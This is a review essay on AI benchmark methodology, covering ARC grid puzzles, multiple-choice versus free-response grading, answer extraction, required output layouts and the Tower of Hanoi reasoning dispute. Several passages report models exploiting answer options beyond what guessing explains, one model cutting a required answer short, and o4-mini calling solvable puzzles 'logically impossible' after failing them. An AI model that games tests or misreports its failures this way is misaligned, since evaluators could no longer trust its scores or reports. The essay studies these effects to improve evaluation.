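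A model that describes a grid as "a green L-shape above a yellow square" has already grouped the cells into objects. In many puzzles, choosing the right grouping is a good part of finding the rule. Describing images in isolation prevents comparisons between them, but it doesn't prevent this kind of abstraction. Wang and colleagues could reply that grouping counts as perception because people do it effortlessly. That definition is reasonable, but the result then depends on it as well as on the experiment. Accurate descriptions can also differ greatly in how much of this abstraction they include. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports an experiment on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 in which a plain cell-by-cell text scored 3 out of 28 against an answer key, while a description that added guesses about each object's role and relations between objects scored 25.

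The extra computation may matter more for the same-model gains. When the model wrote descriptions, it produced much more text before answering, and the ordinary condition had no matching step. *VisRes Bench* (Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models on the same puzzle images with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Thinking raised scores on single-rule puzzles by 12 to 19 points. Wang and colleagues used different models and puzzles, but these gains are similar to or larger than the 11 to 12.5 points they attribute to perception.

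Swapping the describer on ACRE avoids this problem. LLaVA-1.5 solved the puzzles in two stages both times, and its score rose by 48 points when GPT-4o's descriptions replaced its own. GPT-4o may also have done some useful abstracting, but its more accurate perception is the most likely explanation for most of the gain.

The table of errors can also understate reasoning failures, because a misreading can hide one that would have come later. On Mini-ARC, misreadings fell from 39 to 24 when GPT-4o had its own descriptions, but the number of solved puzzles rose only from 6 to 13, and reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. On Bongard-LOGO, reasoning errors rose from 6 to 14. These errors increased because GPT-4o got far enough in more of the puzzles for its reasoning to fail, not because it had become worse at reasoning.

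We can use the same counts to estimate how well GPT-4o reasoned when it read a puzzle correctly. With images only, the reviewers found no misreading in 11 of the 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, and GPT-4o solved 6 of those. With descriptions, they found no misreading in 26, and it solved 13. The success rate was about half both times, which supports Wang and colleagues' view that the descriptions mainly helped with perception. However, the numbers are small, and the labels depend on written reasoning, which can misrepresent what a model did.

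But the estimate also limits how many failures perfect perception could fix. Suppose GPT-4o would solve half of the 39 puzzles it misread if it saw them correctly. Then perfect perception would fix about 20 of its 44 failures, even though the table labels 39 (89 percent) as perception errors. It would fix fewer if the misread puzzles also had harder rules.

### Separate tests of seeing and reasoning

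VisRes Bench tests perception and reasoning separately, using puzzles made from real photographs. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid with one photograph missing, which the model picks from four options. In the simpler puzzles, one attribute, such as the number of objects, follows a rule along each row. In the harder ones, several attributes vary together. To test perception, Malagurski Törtei and colleagues asked the model for the colour, count or orientation in a single random cell. To test reasoning, they replaced each photograph with a phrase such as "3 blue globes" and gave the answer options as text too.

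GPT-5 named the right colour in 97.6 percent of single cells and the right count in 94.2 percent, but the right orientation in only 49.6 percent, with four answers to choose from. On the puzzles, its scores were much higher with text:

| | Photographs (%) | Text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One attribute | 49.8 | 85.0 |
| Several attributes | 34.4 | 66.0 |

The orientation puzzles show a clear perception failure. When the rule was simply that every object in a row faced the same way, GPT-5 scored 22 percent, slightly below chance. It scored 96 percent on the equivalent colour puzzles.

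A model that reads single cells accurately can still often misread a whole grid. If GPT-5 reads the count correctly in 94.2 percent of photographs and its errors are independent, it will read all eight in a grid correctly only 62 percent of the time (0.942 to the eighth power). It doesn't always need all eight, but 94.2 percent accuracy on single photographs is not enough to rule out perception as a cause of failure.

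In the colour puzzles, by contrast, misread colours can't account for all of GPT-5's failures. It scored only 51 percent when two photographs in each row shared a colour and the third differed. Its accuracy on single cells was 97.6 percent, so it should have read all twelve photographs correctly, including the four options, about 75 percent of the time. The 97.6 percent figure is a poor estimate of how well GPT-5 recognises colours in general, because Malagurski Törtei and colleagues had used GPT-5 to check the colour labels and discarded any photograph on which it disagreed. It is still informative here because the puzzles came from the same filtered collection.

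Malagurski Törtei and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is in turning images into symbols rather than in logical inference. The differences of 35 and 32 points between text and photographs partly support this. But GPT-5 also failed a third of the harder puzzles in text, where it had no images to interpret. The phrases also named only a few attributes of the photographs, so the model had less work to do in picking out what mattered. The test's image size also caused some of the errors on photographs. When the researchers enlarged the images from 512 to 2,048 pixels on each side, GPT-5's scores rose by about 6 points on the simpler puzzles and 8 on the harder ones.

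### Pictures for finding the rule, lists for applying it

Pictures can also affect one step of a puzzle differently from another. Zhang and colleagues had three models state the rule of an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in words and then apply it, and varied the form of the grids at each step.

| | Rule from lists, applied to lists (%) | Rule from pictures, applied to lists (%) | Rule from pictures, applied to pictures (%) |
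|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.50 | 13.50 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.25 | 38.75 | 23.75 |
| o4-mini | 42.50 | 45.50 | 25.00 |

Models found slightly better rules from pictures, by 3 to 3.5 points. On 400 puzzles, a difference that small could be luck for any one model, but all three showed it. Models lost much more when they applied the rules to pictures. o4-mini's score fell from 45.5 to 25 percent with the same rules. An evaluator who tested it only on pictures couldn't tell that its rules were good enough to solve many more puzzles.

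This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' error counts on Mini-ARC, where GPT-4o mostly misread the demonstrations and hardly ever failed to apply the rule. The difference probably comes partly from how they counted errors. If a model misreads both the demonstrations and the test input, their table includes only the first error. Zhang and colleagues supplied the rule, so errors at the later step became visible. Their grids were also larger, with up to 900 cells instead of 25, which gives a model more chances to mistake one cell for another.

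In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) trained a small vision network, with 18 million parameters and no language component, to turn the input image directly into the output image. During training they drew each grid at a random size and position on a larger canvas, so the network could learn to recognize a shape regardless of its size or position. The training data were the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles and extra examples of the same rules. For each new puzzle, they trained the network further on that puzzle's demonstrations for about 70 seconds, then took a vote among its answers to 510 differently placed copies of the test grid. The network solved 54.5 percent of the evaluation puzzles, and a combination of several networks solved 60.4 percent, close to the crowd-workers' average.

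The result shows that built-in assumptions about two-dimensional space can replace a great deal of language training, but it is much weaker evidence that ARC tests vision instead of reasoning. Hu and colleagues call reflection, symmetry and gravity visual concepts, while Wang and colleagues would count "reflect the shape" as a rule that the solver has to infer. The network has no separate stages for seeing and inferring, so its score doesn't show which description is right. High scores also don't require a visual design. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists three general-purpose models with high scores on ARC-AGI-1: GPT-5.2 Pro at 90.5 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 at 93 percent and Gemini 3 Deep Think at 96 percent.

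### Familiarity with the format

Models can also get better at ARC through practice with its format. ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think without mentioning ARC or explaining that the numbers stood for colours. But in its written reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns them. This mapping is arbitrary, so the model had almost certainly learned it from its training data.

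ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that ARC data is well represented in the model, but could not tell whether Google had trained on it deliberately or how much it helped. The official test puzzles are private, so the colour code is not evidence that Gemini had memorised their answers. A model that recognises the format may still find it easier to read the grid and guess what kind of rule to look for. Renumbering the colours at random in each puzzle could measure part of this advantage. Most rules would stay the same, so a lower score would suggest that the model relied on the familiar code. The model would still keep any benefit from having seen hundreds of similar rules.

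Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have risen so quickly that it is no longer much use for comparing perception and reasoning in the best systems. In December 2025, the best verified commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 percent, and a system built around Gemini 3 Pro scored 54 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later, four teams in the annual competition passed 85 percent on the private puzzles. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 percent, so perfect perception could add at most 8.75 points to that score.

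Some of these systems also avoid the steps where earlier models failed. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard. Its language model writes, tests and revises programs that transform the grids. A program reads every cell exactly and doesn't drop a row when it writes out the answer, so the score is weak evidence of how well the language model could read or copy a grid by itself.

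## Answer formats: multiple choice, free response and required layouts

An ARC puzzle requires a whole grid as its answer, but many other benchmarks are multiple choice, because a program can easily score a letter. In *constructed-response* or free-response items, the system has to produce the answer itself, which may be a number, a sentence or an essay. The format affects how high the scores are and which skills they depend on.

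### What educational researchers found

Researchers have long compared multiple-choice and free-response tests by asking whether they rank students in the same order. In *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977), Traub and Fisher wrote two sets of mathematical reasoning items and two sets of verbal comprehension items in three formats each, and gave the 12 tests to 199 eighth-grade students. They found little sign of a format effect in mathematics and weak evidence that the free-response verbal items measured something different. In 2003, Michael Rodriguez combined 56 correlations from earlier studies. After correcting for measurement error, he found that the correlation between formats was close to 1 when both used the same questions, but lower when the questions differed, particularly if some were essays.

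Scores on two formats can have a correlation near 1 even when one format is harder. If every student lost 20 points when the options were removed, the ranking would stay the same. The formats can also test different skills, if students who have one skill tend to have the other. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) reviews evidence that students can pick the right option without fully understanding the material, and that multiple-choice scores on a reading passage partly reflect what the reader already knew about its subject. Free-response scores, however, can be noisy. On some Advanced Placement exams, scores on the free-response questions correlated more closely with the multiple-choice part than with one another.

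### Correcting for guessing

Suppose a system knows the answers to a share K of the items and picks at random among n options on the rest. Its expected score S is:

S = K + (1 − K)/n, so K = (S − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

With four options and a score of 70 percent, K is (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60 percent. Out of 100 questions, the system answers 60 correctly without guessing and gets 10 of the other 40 right by chance. Subtracting a third of a point for each wrong answer gives the same result, since 70 − 30/3 = 60.

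The correction assumes that a system either knows the answer or has no idea. Suppose it knows 40 answers and can rule out two of the four options on each of the other 60 items. It will guess 30 of those correctly and score 70, and the formula will again give 60. Ruling out options may take knowledge, but the system could produce only 40 of the answers without seeing the options.

A plausible wrong option causes the opposite error. If a system can answer 60 questions correctly and chooses such an option on all the others, it scores 60, which the formula reduces to 47. Land and Bikel (2026) allowed for this in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, which modelled the answers of 114 AI models. They first set the guessing rate to one half or one quarter, depending on the number of options, and then estimated it separately for each item, because it can fall below chance when many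 models choose the same wrong option.

Models may also favour a particular letter or position, as Zheng and colleagues showed in 2023. If a system can answer 60 items and picks A on the rest, and A is right on 40 percent of those, it will score 76, or 68 after the correction. Evaluators can average out this advantage by presenting each item several times with the options in different orders. Letters can also lower scores. Balepur and colleagues describe *symbol binding* errors, in which a model appears to have the right answer but attaches the wrong letter to it.

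Balepur and colleagues recommend scoring rules that discourage guessing, such as deducting points for wrong answers while letting the model abstain. If a question has four options and a wrong answer loses a third of a point, a random guess gains nothing on average. The rule changes the model's behaviour only if the instructions explain it and the model acts on it.

### Finding the answer in the options

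Options can give away the answer even without the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They tested it on items it had not trained on:

| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Options only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25 | 39 |
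| MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options | 10 | 41 |
| TruthfulQA v2, common misconceptions | 50 | 83 |
| MMMU-Pro, questions about images | 10 | 51 |

MMLU-Pro added wrong options to leave less room for guessing, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of them, and machine-written options may be easier to tell apart from the original ones.

These figures measure how much information the options contain, not how much of it models use. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23 percent from the MMLU-Pro options alone. A model that can see the question may also not need such clues. *BenchMarker* (2026) compared flawed and sound items using ten models and found no consistent advantage on items with shortcuts. Models scored lower on items that broke two or more rules of good question writing, so multiple choice can also underestimate what a model knows.

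Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested whether models use the options while reasoning. They gave 27 models questions from 15 benchmarks, with and without options, and compared the multiple-choice score with what free response plus random guessing would produce. For four options:

excess = multiple-choice score − (0.75 × free-response score + 0.25)

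A model that scores 60 percent in free response should get 70 percent with options by guessing on the questions it can't solve. If it gets 90 percent, that is 20 points more than guessing explains. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with options than without, which in nearly every case was more than guessing could explain. Models trained to reason at length gained the most. Working out an approximate answer and picking the nearest option seems to explain only part of their gain, since Raman and colleagues saw this in only about 23 percent of the cases where a reasoning model succeeded with options and failed without them.

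Raman and colleagues also replaced one option with a version of "none of the above", which was the right answer a quarter of the time on four-option items. Most models' scores fell by 2 to 15 points, as expected if they had been relying on elimination. But some of the fall may reflect a tendency to avoid that option. When it was correct, DeepSeek R1 70B chose it only 58 percent of the time. The 30-to-40-point gap may also be too large, because free responses were graded by fixed rules that could mark a correct answer wrong if its form was unexpected.

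An agent answering a multiple-choice question about a video can use the options to decide which parts to watch, or only to choose its final answer. To separate these uses, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, let three agents search without options, saved each run, and revealed the options at the last step. Across 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, this lowered scores by at most 3.4 points compared with showing the options from the start. So the options hardly helped the agents search, although they could still have helped them eliminate answers at the end.

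Raman and colleagues found a larger advantage from seeing the options before reasoning, perhaps because the questions differed. A solver can test each option in a mathematics problem by substituting it into the equation, but an agent answering a question about a video still has to find the relevant scene.

### Grading free responses

Removing the options prevents these shortcuts but makes grading harder. Chandak and colleagues propose *answer matching*, in which a second model receives the question and the reference answer and checks whether the response is equivalent to the reference. They tested it on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check by rule, and measured agreement with the rule-based grades using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

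| How Qwen2.5-7B's answers were graded | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matching against the reference answer | 0.98 |

In 85 percent of the disagreements under multiple choice, the model got the item right with options but couldn't solve it without them. Judging options separately gave an accuracy of about 50 percent, close to the 52 percent from answer matching, but the two methods often marked different items correct. Two formats can therefore produce similar averages but different results on which items the model can solve.

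MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, have no rule-based grades, so people graded 800 responses. Answer matching with recent models agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. More than half of the questions couldn't be used without their options, for example because they had several good answers. Removing them left a larger share of science and mathematics, so the free-response version covers a narrower range of knowledge.

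Changing the answer format seems to alter the ranking of some groups of models but not others. Several of the 17 models that Chandak and colleagues ranked moved up or down significantly. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six chatbots answered the same 150 questions about the news in both formats. Free-response scores were lower, but the ranking was identical. Six chatbots with well-separated scores can keep their order through changes that would reorder a closely matched group.

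How free responses are graded can affect a score more than removing the options does. On EgoSchema, a benchmark about first-person videos, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 80.6 percent with options. When Piercy and colleagues removed the options, one AI judge accepted only 22.6 percent of its answers and another accepted 30.2 percent. But when a separate model matched the same free responses to the nearest option, the score was 73.9 percent. The judges counted an answer as correct only if they rated it at least 80 out of 100. The average rating was about 58, so many answers were probably incomplete rather than wrong. Matching is more lenient, because a vague answer only has to be closer to the right option than to the others. A fair score for Gemini's understanding of the videos is probably between the judges' scores and the matching score.

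### Getting the answer out of the response

Before grading, a program often has to find the final answer in a long response. The standard code for MMLU-Pro looks for the words "answer is" followed by a letter. As a last resort, it takes the last capital letter from A to J that stands alone, which could be the pronoun "I". *ABCD* (2026) used similar rules and found that the first rule worked on more than 95 percent of responses from most models. It worked on only 70 to 80 percent of responses from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting problems such as missing spaces.

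These failures are more common for some models than others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a set of extraction rules failed on 47.4 percent of MMLU-Pro responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but on 6.0 percent from the 70-billion-parameter version. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the grid puzzles, the rates were 8.1 and 0 percent. A leaderboard that counted these failures as wrong answers would exaggerate the difference in knowledge between the two models, especially on MMLU-Pro, the harder test.

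Evaluators don't agree on how to count a response when their program can't extract an answer from it. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) records extraction failures separately from wrong answers but counts both as incorrect. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) drops such responses, which were 17 percent of the total on average. Suppose a model gives 60 correct answers, 23 wrong ones and 17 that the program can't read. Its score is 60 percent if the unreadable responses count as wrong and 72 percent if the evaluator drops them. Its true accuracy could be anywhere from 60 to 77 percent.

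A hand check can settle most of this uncertainty. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checked 500 responses and found that its program had extracted 98.7 percent of the answers. *LogicSkills* (2026) used a model to extract answers and checked 100 of the extractions against the original responses, ignoring whether the answers were correct. One extraction was clearly wrong and another was ambiguous.

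### Sensitivity to the wording of the prompt

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues reported that small changes to a prompt's layout could change a model's score considerably, and many researchers concluded that language models were fragile. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected that rigid scoring was partly responsible for the variation. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions. When they scored ARC-Challenge the usual way, by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the options, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the 12 versions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point.

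The rankings of four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between rankings under different prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92. This stability doesn't require an AI judge, since a careful rule-based grader for MATH was already about as stable. Better grading helped less on GPQA-Diamond, where the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

An average score can also stay stable while individual answers change. People graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. On 27 percent of the questions overall, and 48 percent of those from GPQA-Diamond, at least one prompt changed whether the answer was correct. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling didn't cause these changes. Hua and colleagues are right that scoring caused much of the apparent fragility in overall scores, but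 failing a problem under one prompt is still weak evidence that a model can't solve it.

Software mistakes, such as using the wrong *chat template* (the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply), can have similar effects. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), this mistake lowered accuracy by 4.8 points in multiple choice and 5.8 points in free response.

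### Requiring a particular layout

Many applications need a model's answer in JSON or another strict format. In an early study of the effects, *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam and colleagues asked models to fill in two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. They found that such restrictions made the models reason worse. This differs from failed extraction because the answer itself changes.

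*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured how requiring a layout affected accuracy on mathematics, science and logic questions, using ten models and four layouts. It counted correct answers even when the layout was invalid. All six open models lost accuracy on average, by 1 to 7 points. Their overall accuracy was 61.5 percent without a required layout, 57.3 percent when they were asked for one, and 55.7 percent when they were also forced to produce valid output by blocking any token that would break the layout. Forcing raised the share of valid responses from 55.7 to 92.2 percent. Most of the accuracy loss therefore came from asking for the layout.

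The open models recovered most of the loss when they answered freely first and then rewrote the answer in the required layout. In many cases they scored higher this way than with ordinary free answers, so the second step probably helped in itself. Three of the four closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost nothing on average when asked for a layout.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) seems to contradict this, but most of the loss it reports came from the token limit. On difficult MATH problems, Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7 percent with free reasoning and 52.5 percent with JSON. Fan's JSON layout was much more elaborate than the one Lee and colleagues used, and 49 percent of the responses reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the JSON score rose to 84.0 percent. With a simple JSON layout, Haiku did no worse than with free reasoning.

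Some scores drop even when the model has enough space. GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, fell from 62.3 to 34.3 percent without reaching the limit, and raising the limit hardly helped. Fan argues that keeping track of brackets and fields competes with reasoning when a problem is about as hard as the model can handle. A layout can also leave the model nowhere to write out its reasoning. GPT-4o scored 17 percent when the JSON had only an answer field and 59 percent when it also had a field for reasoning.

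Evidence about stronger models is less clear. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2 percent on AIME competition problems with free reasoning and 91.0 percent with JSON, but a difference of seven problems out of 133 could be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no loss in the main experiment. When Fan later repeated the elaborate JSON condition, Sonnet scored 60 and 63 percent instead of 93, while its scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to an unannounced change in how the company served the model. Even if that is right, the change affected only the elaborate JSON condition, so it is too early to conclude that format requirements don't hurt Sonnet's performance.

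### Reporting layout as a separate score

Following a layout is a useful ability, and a missing bracket is a real failure when another program has to read the output. But it isn't evidence of bad reasoning, so the two abilities need separate scores. Consider two systems:

| | Correct content (%) | Valid layout (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System E | 80 | 70 | 59 |
| System F | 60 | 98 | 59 |

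A benchmark that reports only the last column shows a tie. But E is much better at solving the problems, and its developers may be able to correct the layout with a retry or a conversion program. F's wrong answers are harder to fix. Someone who needs a system that works today without extra software has no reason to prefer either.

*WORTH Benchmark* (2026) reports format compliance and content scores separately. In one test episode, 22 of 30 responses followed the required layout completely, but the evaluators could score the content of all 30. In the other, 25 of 40 followed it completely, and the evaluators could score the content of 37. They excluded the remaining three from the content score instead of giving them zero. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests everyday digital work, gives zero to any output that violates the required format. This rule makes little difference to the strongest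 systems it tested, which broke the format in 1 of 308 runs, but it could matter much more for weaker ones.

Evaluators can't tell from separate scores whether the layout made the content worse. If E scored 80 percent in JSON but would have scored 88 percent in plain text, both figures in its row could be accurate and still understate its reasoning. To detect that loss, evaluators also need a substitution test that removes the layout, gives the model enough room to finish in both conditions, and applies the same standard for a correct answer.

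## Output limits and unsolvable items: the Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In June 2025 the puzzle became central to a public argument about whether AI models can reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that models solved small versions of such puzzles and failed completely on larger ones. Critics replied that output limits kept the models from writing out their answers, and that some of the puzzles had no solution.

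### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The study used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, all of which researchers can make harder by adding pieces. In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers swap places. In Blocks World, the solver restacks blocks into a given order. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another agent unless the actor's own agent is present. The models had to list every move. A program simulated the list and gave credit only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal.

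Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Versions that answered without writing out their reasoning first did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On larger puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero. Close to that point, the reasoning models also began to write less before answering, although they were mostly well below their token limits.

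In a further experiment, the prompt included a method for solving the puzzle. This is a substitution test for the step of finding a strategy, and the models still failed at about the same sizes as before. For the Tower of Hanoi, that is good evidence that finding the strategy wasn't the obstacle. The evidence is weaker for Checker Jumping, because the method supplied was to try every possible move and back out of dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search.

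### How long the answers are

A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The solver has to move all the smaller disks off the largest one before moving it, then move them all back on top, so each extra disk doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, the best-known reply to the study, Lawsen (2025) estimates that each move takes 10 tokens to write down.

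| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The Claude and DeepSeek models could write at most 64,000 tokens, too few to list the moves for 13 disks or more. Listing the moves for 12 disks left only about 23,000 tokens for thinking. The prompt also told the models to write out the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution. A model that did so once while thinking and again in its answer would have needed 81,900 tokens for 12 disks.

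Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, count 8 tokens per move, which also puts the ceiling near 13 disks, and they call the collapse a "resource cliff". But the reasoning models started to fail at seven or eight disks, and the token limit left room to write the 10-disk solution six times. The limit explains the zero scores on the largest puzzles, but not where accuracy fell. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those zeros by leaving out puzzles with more than 12 disks.

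The position of the first wrong move is even better evidence, because when a token limit cuts a list short, the moves before the cutoff are correct. *The Illusion of Thinking* describes failures in which the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten.

### Small errors in a long list

A model can also fail because it has to get so many moves right in a row. If it makes each move correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, the probability of a perfect list of m moves is pᵐ. These are the chances of success in percent:

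| Errors per move | 5 disks | 8 disks | 10 disks | 15 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 73 | 8 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97 | 77 | 36 | under 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.7 | 97 | 90 | 4 |

Because the number of moves doubles with each disk, a constant error rate per move produces a sudden drop in the share of puzzles solved. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent of its eight-disk puzzles. An error rate of 0.67 percent per move would give that score, along with about 43 percent at seven disks and 3 percent at nine. In 25 attempts at nine disks, you would expect fewer than one success, so the graph would show a collapse even though the model was just as accurate on each move.

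Shojaee and colleagues tested a related explanation, that random token sampling spoils long lists. They reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the most probable token, and it failed slightly earlier, at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out bad luck in sampling but not accumulating errors, because a model can also give the wrong move the highest probability.

Other results are harder to explain with a constant error rate. If the rate were constant, the first mistake should come at about the same point however tall the stack is, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with 12. It also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, sometimes as early as the fourth move, when errors had had little chance to accumulate.

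Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, separated the length of the move list from the size of the puzzle. They always used ten disks but varied how many of the first moves they asked for. They labelled the disks at random so that models couldn't recite a memorised solution, and they supplied a rule for which disk to move next. Accuracy still collapsed as the lists got longer. The simple formula pᵐ fitted their data poorly, which they attribute to correlated errors. They got a much better fit with a two-parameter formula, in which small disturbances build up over the text until the model produces a wrong token.

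They conclude that accumulated noise, not a failure of reasoning, causes the collapse. A good fit can't establish that mechanism, but the experiment shows that length alone can produce a collapse. As with a lost bracket, the relevance of such slips depends on the claim being tested. They are weak evidence about whether a model can work out how to solve the puzzle, but strong evidence about whether it can carry out a long procedure unaided.

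### Lawsen's reply

The AI model Claude Opus wrote most of Lawsen's reply. The reply's first version stated that the Tower of Hanoi experiments "systematically exceed" the models' output limits, while the second says that they "risk exceeding" them. The original calculation assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again after every move, which would use up 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen now accepts that most models failed well before the limit.

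The revised argument is that models stop early to avoid an overly long answer. Lawsen quotes one model's output: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A model that abbreviates hasn't followed the instructions, but it may well be able to produce the remaining moves. Stopping early could also explain why models wrote less near the collapse. However, Lawsen doesn't report how often it happened, and it can't explain lists that contain a wrong move near the start.

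Lawsen also asked four models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. This changes too much for a substitution test, because the computer that runs the program makes all 32,767 moves and keeps track of the disks. The model therefore doesn't have to execute the method or type out the moves. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, which a model may remember. The result shows that models know the method, but the experiment with the supplied algorithm already suggested that knowing the method wasn't enough.

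The objection to River Crossing is much better. The study used a three-seat boat for four or more pairs, and with that boat the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that a boat with four or more seats can carry any number of pairs across, while a boat with k seats, where k is two or three, can carry at most 2k − 1 pairs. Every model scored zero on the unsolvable puzzles, and the scoring program could not give credit to a model that correctly answered that there was no solution.

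The results on the faulty River Crossing items were meaningless, and Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted the puzzle to five pairs or fewer. They point out that most of the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, a solvable size.

Giving credit for the answer "impossible" isn't enough to fix such items. Khan and colleagues found that o4-mini, working without tools, sometimes declared solvable versions "logically impossible" after failing to solve them. A model that does this whenever it gets stuck would appear to recognize unsolvable puzzles. To measure whether a model can tell solvable puzzles from unsolvable ones, a test needs both kinds at similar sizes and a prompt that allows "no solution" as an answer.

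Lawsen found a milder fault in Blocks World. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, but the scoring program accepted any valid one. The shortest solution is much harder to find, so a model that followed the instructions may have spent its effort on a requirement that didn't affect its score.

### Shorter answers, one step at a time

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether output length was the main problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position that the previous moves had reached. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. This is strong evidence against the output limit as the cause, but solving eight disks still required 255 correct moves in succession, so errors could accumulate as before. Two copies of the model that took turns did worse and had trouble with as few as four disks.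 They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, saw similar loops when models made one move at a time with a software tool. The tool blocked illegal moves and showed the new position after each legal one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 still collapsed at smaller puzzle sizes than when they wrote the whole list of moves at once. Because the models could undo bad moves, the failures look more like poor planning than slips. However, the study made only one run per setting, and neither model was in its reasoning mode.

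Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got a very different result from the same puzzle. Their system solved it with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. It made a separate call to a model for every move and supplied only the information needed for that move, whereas Su and colleagues had included the full history. It also repeated each call until one answer was ahead of all others by k votes. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and has only one plausible wrong answer, the right one wins with probability:

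pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p at 0.99, a lead of three votes cuts the error rate from one in a hundred to about one in a million. That would give the system a 34 percent chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle, and a lead of four would raise it to 99 percent. Voting helps only if the model is more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one, and relatively small models without a reasoning mode were accurate enough. A model can therefore be reliable at single moves and still have almost no chance of writing the full list on its own. But the perfect score should be credited to the whole system, because people had already divided the task into steps and the voting added a lot of computation.

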